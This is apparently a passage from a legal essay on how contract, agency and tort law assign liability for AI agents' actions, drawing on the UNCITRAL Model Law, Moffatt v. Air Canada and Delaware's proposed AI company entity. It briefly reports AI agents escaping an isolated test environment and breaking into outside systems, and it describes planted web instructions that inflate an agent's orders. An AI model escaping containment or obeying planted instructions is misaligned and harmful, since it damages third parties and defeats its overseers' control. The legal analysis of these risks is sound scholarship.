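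For the coffee order, these factors all point to the grocery chain. But they can conflict, as when an online marketplace runs a purchasing system for hundreds of small cafés. The marketplace deploys and controls the system, but the cafés get the coffee. The guide does not rank the factors, although the purpose of the contract suggests that each café is the buyer. Article 7 also leaves agency law in place between people and companies, so the marketplace could be using the system on a café's behalf.

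An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution, so the order for 50,000 cases is still the chain's, even if nobody could have predicted it. Like the earlier texts, Article 7 leaves other law to decide whether the chain must pay. If it must, the Model Law does not affect any claim the chain may have against the system's supplier.

The drafters considered a further rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended when its system acted. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it began operating, which is close to the majority's approach in Quoine. UNCITRAL left this to judges, mainly because national requirements vary.

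### When the output is a surprise

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. Under the exception in Article 8, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. For the coffee orders, the result is much the same as under the American law of mistake. The chain could probably escape an order for 50,000 cases but not one for 700.

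However, Article 8 helps a user like Allen and Widdison's merchant, who had no belief about the sale, because a court asks only what the merchant could reasonably have expected. A developer's notice that the system sometimes misprices goods could count against the user, because information about how a system works may be relevant to what its user could have expected. UNCITRAL accepted that users might not understand such information.

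Countries can enact the rest of the Model Law without Article 8. Opponents of the article argued that existing law could already deal with unexpected outputs and that a new rule might interfere with it. Article 8 also treats a bad bargain differently depending on whether software or a person made it, a distinction UNCITRAL normally tries to avoid. But the court in Quoine was divided over how existing law applied even to deterministic software, so there is a reasonable case for a special rule.

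Article 8 did not exist when the Quoine trades took place in 2017, and no court has applied it to them. If it applied, the two customers would first have to show that the buy orders were theirs. This could be disputed, because Quoine deployed and controlled the software that placed the orders, partly to protect its own loans. But the software was closing the customers' positions on their accounts, and the litigation proceeded on the basis that they were the buyers. The customers could then argue convincingly that they had no reason to expect a price 250 times the market rate, even though they knew that forced purchases would take place at the best price available.

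The harder issue is what B2C2 should have known. The guide assesses the user's expectations at the time of the action, but gives no time for assessing the other party's knowledge. B2C2 could argue that a reasonable company in its position would also have left its software unattended. But if that argument succeeded, Article 8 would hardly ever apply when both sides use automated systems. So a court should probably ask, as Mance did, what a trader who saw the price would have known. On that reading, B2C2 could not rely on the orders.

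B2C2 would have a better argument based on the exchange's terms, which made filled orders irreversible. Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and a court might treat that term as such an agreement. Even if the customers defeated this argument, Article 8 would only stop B2C2 from relying on the orders against them. It does not give an exchange the power to cancel trades, so Quoine would still have to justify cancelling B2C2's trades.

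### Automation as an excuse

Article 10 prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule "on the sole ground that it used an automated system", unless the law provides otherwise. If the exporter's system fails to ship the coffee, the exporter is in breach just as if an employee had forgotten to ship it. The article also covers breaches of consumer law, data protection law and rules on AI.

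An earlier idea was to require a system's operator to ensure that it complies with the law. UNCITRAL moved away from this as it focused on the contracting parties, since the operator may be a third party. Article 10 therefore imposes no new duty on a developer or platform. It removes an excuse for breaking a legal rule, but the rule itself must come from other law.

No enactment of the Model Law was known as of December 2026. UNCITRAL (2026) listed six enactments for 2025, all of other model laws, on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. The Commonwealth Secretariat published a Model Law on Digital Trade in 2025 that builds on UNCITRAL's texts and includes automated contracting, so some countries may adopt similar rules through it. The Convention's parties remain bound by Article 12, which contains no attribution rule.

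## AI agents since 2024: what the rules settle about liability and what they leave open

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site wrote that travellers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the site, which the chatbot had linked to, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid full price in both directions and applied for the discount within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered only a coupon.

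In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

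Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. The existence of a contract was not at issue, because nobody disputed that Moffatt had bought the tickets. Treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own was therefore not enough to make the airline liable. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won despite giving the same wrong answer.

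The decision also gives little guidance on newer systems. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot only answered questions, whereas an AI agent can spend its user's money.

### An order for 1,000 filters

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to buy 100 filters for at most $600. The agent instead orders 1,000 for $6,000 from a seller whose own system accepts the order automatically. The price per filter is normal, the shop has never bought from this seller before, and nothing about the order looks odd.

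Under the US Act of 1999, there is very probably a contract. The owner agreed to deal electronically by sending the agent out to buy, and section 14 allows two programs to form a contract that nobody has reviewed. The order is the offer and the seller's confirmation is the acceptance. A court that follows the official comments would treat the AI agent as the owner's tool, and so the order as the owner's act under section 9. The $600 limit does not change this, because it was a private instruction to the owner's software that the seller never saw.

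The Act's rules on errors do not help much. The agent chose the wrong quantity before it sent anything, and the parties had not agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes. Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error in dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, but here the owner gave the right instruction and the owner's own agent got it wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore reads the section too broadly when it suggests that individuals can avoid purchases by their AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. An owner who had mistyped the instruction could perhaps argue that the AI agent belongs to the developer that runs it, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent is the user's tool.

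The remaining defence is unilateral mistake. The owner was wrong about something basic, the number of filters, and is worse off as a result. But the seller did not cause the mistake and had no reason to know of it, and paying a normal price for usable goods is unlikely to be unconscionable. A court might also decide that the owner took the risk by letting the agent spend money without a limit on the payment card. The owner is therefore probably bound. If the owner cancels before the filters ship and the seller can sell them to someone else, though, the seller's damages will normally be much less than the full price of $6,000.

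The UN Model Law of 2024 gives the same result. Article 7 attributes the order to the person who used the system for that purpose. A surprising result does not by itself defeat attribution, so the owner could not avoid the order just by arguing that the purpose was to buy 100 filters. Article 8 would not help the owner either, because the seller had no reason to know that the order was unexpected.

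### The same order under agency law

If the law treated the AI as the owner's legal agent, the AI would have no actual authority to exceed the $600 limit. Less specific instructions can imply broader authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who is told only to get an urgent document to another city by morning. The assistant probably has implied authority to use the most expensive courier, but an express spending limit would rule out that interpretation.

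The seller would therefore need apparent authority, based on something the owner did. If the owner had opened an account with the seller in the shop's name and connected the agent to it, that would probably be enough. If the agent had arrived at the seller's website with only a card number, the seller could rely on little that the owner did, and the owner might not be bound. Desai and Riedl point out that a human agent who conceals the principal's existence becomes a party to the contract. That lets the other side sue the agent, which doesn't help if the agent is a program.

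If the order instead included a note reading "maximum budget $600" and the seller's system accepted the order anyway, the seller would have reason to know of the error. The owner would then have a good defence of mistake under American law. Article 8 would probably stop the seller from relying on the order. Agency law would also favour the owner, because the seller could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $6,000.

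Whether the law treats the system as a tool or an agent therefore matters most when the seller is innocent. The user bears the loss under the tool view, while agency law sometimes leaves it with the seller. The tool view seems better here, since the user could have set a spending limit on the card or asked to confirm the purchase, and the seller could not have known about the instruction.

Technology may reduce how often sellers unknowingly accept orders that exceed an AI agent's authority. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that show a merchant how much an AI agent may spend. Desai and Riedl think software can give outsiders more reliable information about authority than human agents do, because a seller's system can block a transaction until it has that information. With such a protocol, the seller could see the owner's otherwise private limit and would find it difficult to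 enforce an order that exceeded it.

Tampering is a harder case. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that cyberattacks can turn AI agents against their users. If the seller had planted instructions on its own page to inflate orders, it would have caused the mistake, and the owner could escape the contract. If a stranger had planted them, both parties would be innocent. The order would still have come from the owner's tool, but it would also resemble a forged signature, which does not ordinarily bind the person whose name was signed.

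### Volition and the choice to use a system

The drafters of the US Act held users responsible partly because a tool has no independent volition, but that reason is less convincing for a system that plans. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors". In one hypothetical, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and the agent has to choose the platform, products, customers and marketing. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, classes computer programs as instrumentalities of their users, but only "at present". Kolt reads those words as leaving room for a different rule as technology advances.

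However, the law has never required that an agent lack a will of its own before its acts can bind someone else. Employers, for example, are bound by contracts that their employees make with authority. *The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state, since courts routinely infer it or impute it to achieve some purpose. On that view, a court can hold the shop owner to the order without deciding whether the software had any intent.

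A better reason, also in the official comments, is that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The user chose to have software do the buying, benefited from the time it saved, and could have set limits. This remains true however autonomous the software becomes. If responsibility shrank as the software became more independent, users could reduce their liability by supervising it less, a danger Kolt also recognises.

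A rule based on the user's choice has limits. In agency law, principals who choose to act through others generally answer only for foreseeable consequences. Kolt doubts that this restriction suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The choice can also be slight, for example when a phone company turns on a shopping feature by default or a developer changes the underlying model overnight. The user's choice is a good reason to protect the seller, but a weaker reason to leave the user with the whole loss when the developer made the error more likely.

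### The dispute over agency law

Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, defended the tool view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) that DeMott regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not the legal agent of either, because agency is a consensual relationship between two persons in which the agent owes duties of loyalty and can be liable for losses. Software cannot consent and has no assets, and technical sophistication does not make it a person.

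DeMott thinks that apparent authority could help outsiders when a company presents a tool as able to act for it. The company could not then avoid liability by saying it had never instructed the tool to produce a particular output. Mik replies that this may be redundant, because the user of a tool is liable anyway. Apparent authority also assumes that the outsider sees a separate agent and principal. A customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon, just as Rivers saw only Air Canada. The doctrine would be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other and no person forms a belief about either.

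Mik is right about the filters, since the owner plainly used the agent and that is all the seller needs. Apparent authority could still matter when it is unclear who the user is. Suppose a manufacturer tells customers that an independent dealer's AI agent can approve refunds on the manufacturer's behalf. The dealer runs the agent, but the manufacturer's statement is a good reason to bind the manufacturer.

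The two scholars also differ over how to treat an AI system's knowledge. Agency law generally charges a principal with material facts that the agent knows, and DeMott suggests that a similar rule for AI could simplify litigation. Such a rule would help with the note about the $600 budget, which reached the seller's system but no human being. Mik urges caution because the agency rule was made for human knowledge, and what a neural network "knows" is difficult to extract. That objection is weaker for a note in an order, which anyone can read afterwards, than for something the system might have inferred from its training data. The majority's test in *Quoine* depends on what the programmer knew, so it would be little help with a general-purpose AI agent.

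Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, uses agency law as a source of ideas without applying it directly to software. Kolt finds it useful for identifying problems, such as when an AI agent has information that its user lacks, interprets vague instructions badly, or serves someone else's interests. But the usual remedies may not work, because fines and dismissal do not deter software and people may be unable to monitor agents that act very quickly and in large numbers.

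Desai and Riedl are more optimistic and criticise Kolt for focusing on principals and neglecting the outsiders whom agency law also protects. They argue that programs can be easier to control than people, because developers can require them to report what they do. Online sellers also decide what other software may do on their systems, so the filter seller could require a second confirmation for large orders. Their argument is persuasive for purchases from merchants that cooperate, but less so for an agent that clicks through an ordinary website like a human customer or enters a system whose owner never invited it.

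Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have persistent and partly hidden influence over what an AI agent does, even while it is supposedly acting for the user. Lee argues that agency law must adapt because it currently has no adequate way to deal with them. If the developer had designed the agent to favour large orders, the filters would still be the owner's purchase, and the rules on attribution would give the owner no claim against the developer.

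### Sharing the loss with the developer

Any such claim depends on other law and on the contract between the owner and the developer. Developers often use that contract to disclaim responsibility for purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user might be unenforceable as unconscionable, but a business that accepted clear terms will usually find this harder to argue than a consumer would. American courts are also generally reluctant to let a buyer recover purely financial losses from a product's maker outside contract.

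Tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, is also difficult to apply when an AI agent injures someone or damages property. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. The article proposes looking at how the person and the system interacted. If the person used the system purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings would apply. If the person and the system planned the task together, courts could borrow their test for independent contractors, which depends on control.

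Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This would often place liability on the developer, which has the results of safety tests and can change the system. For the filters, the developer and the owner might share liability, since the developer could have made the agent check the order against the budget and the owner could have limited the card. Kolt also sees a risk in setting a higher standard of care for specialised agents than for general ones. Large developers might stop building specialised agents, leaving the work to smaller companies with less money for safety.

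### Harm to strangers

The shop owner and the seller chose to deal with someone, but AI agents can also affect parties who made no such choice. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its models had entered outside systems during tests.

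Electronic contracting law is of almost no use here. The US Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and a company has no such agreement with someone who breaks into its systems. The Model Law's attribution rule concerns automated contracting. A court could still treat the agents as tools and reject any suggestion that they alone were responsible, as Rivers did with the chatbot. But it would need a separate basis for liability, such as negligence or a computer intrusion statute, and some of those rules require intent.

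Kolt points to the agency rule that makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising their agents. A similar rule could cover companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, without requiring a court to treat software as a legal agent. After a test like OpenAI's, the main issue would be whether the developer had isolated its agents carefully enough. The developer would have trouble arguing that harm outside the test was unforeseeable, since preventing such harm is a reason to isolate the agents. The case would be harder if a customer had deployed the agents, because the customer and the developer could each blame the other. The victim, unlike the filter seller, would have had no chance to check anyone's authority or refuse a deal.

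### Companies run by AI

Some proposals would give the injured party a separate entity to sue. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed one called the "A-corp". Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, has drafted legislation for another, the artificial intelligence company or AIC.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set out the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. An AI agent would manage each AIC's daily affairs. The AIC could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its single owner, called its member, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the member failed to fund it adequately or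 used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would allow AICs only in a supervised 30-month trial. AICs would have to tell the other party to a deal that they were test entities, and officials could suspend them. Only an organisation formed under Delaware law could apply, so a shop owner trading as an individual would first have to set up a company. The applicant would also have to describe the risks to people who had no dealings with the AIC, and swear that it could switch the agent off. The applicant would remain liable for its own wrongful acts.

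An AIC would easily fit the US Act's definition of a person, which includes "any other legal or commercial entity". If the shop's company had an AIC buy its filters, the AIC, as the buyer, would owe the $6,000. The AI agent would still be a tool, but the AIC's rather than the shop's. The seller would be paid as long as the AIC had enough money, and the shop's other assets would normally be safe. Whether someone in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses would depend almost entirely on how much capital "adequately funded" meant, because the damage from a break-in could far exceed the price of any order.

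The proposal has met resistance. The law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owner from liability, and asks why anyone would want it to (Jenkins, 2026). In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The draft would exempt many records from Delaware's freedom of information law (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly.

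In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for governing AI agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents, by contrast, can act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge.

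Delaware's draft partly meets the objection by requiring every applicant to name an individual as its point of contact with the supervising committee. That person can be found and questioned, but may have had no part in the decision that caused the harm. A company director, by contrast, can usually be asked to explain the decision.
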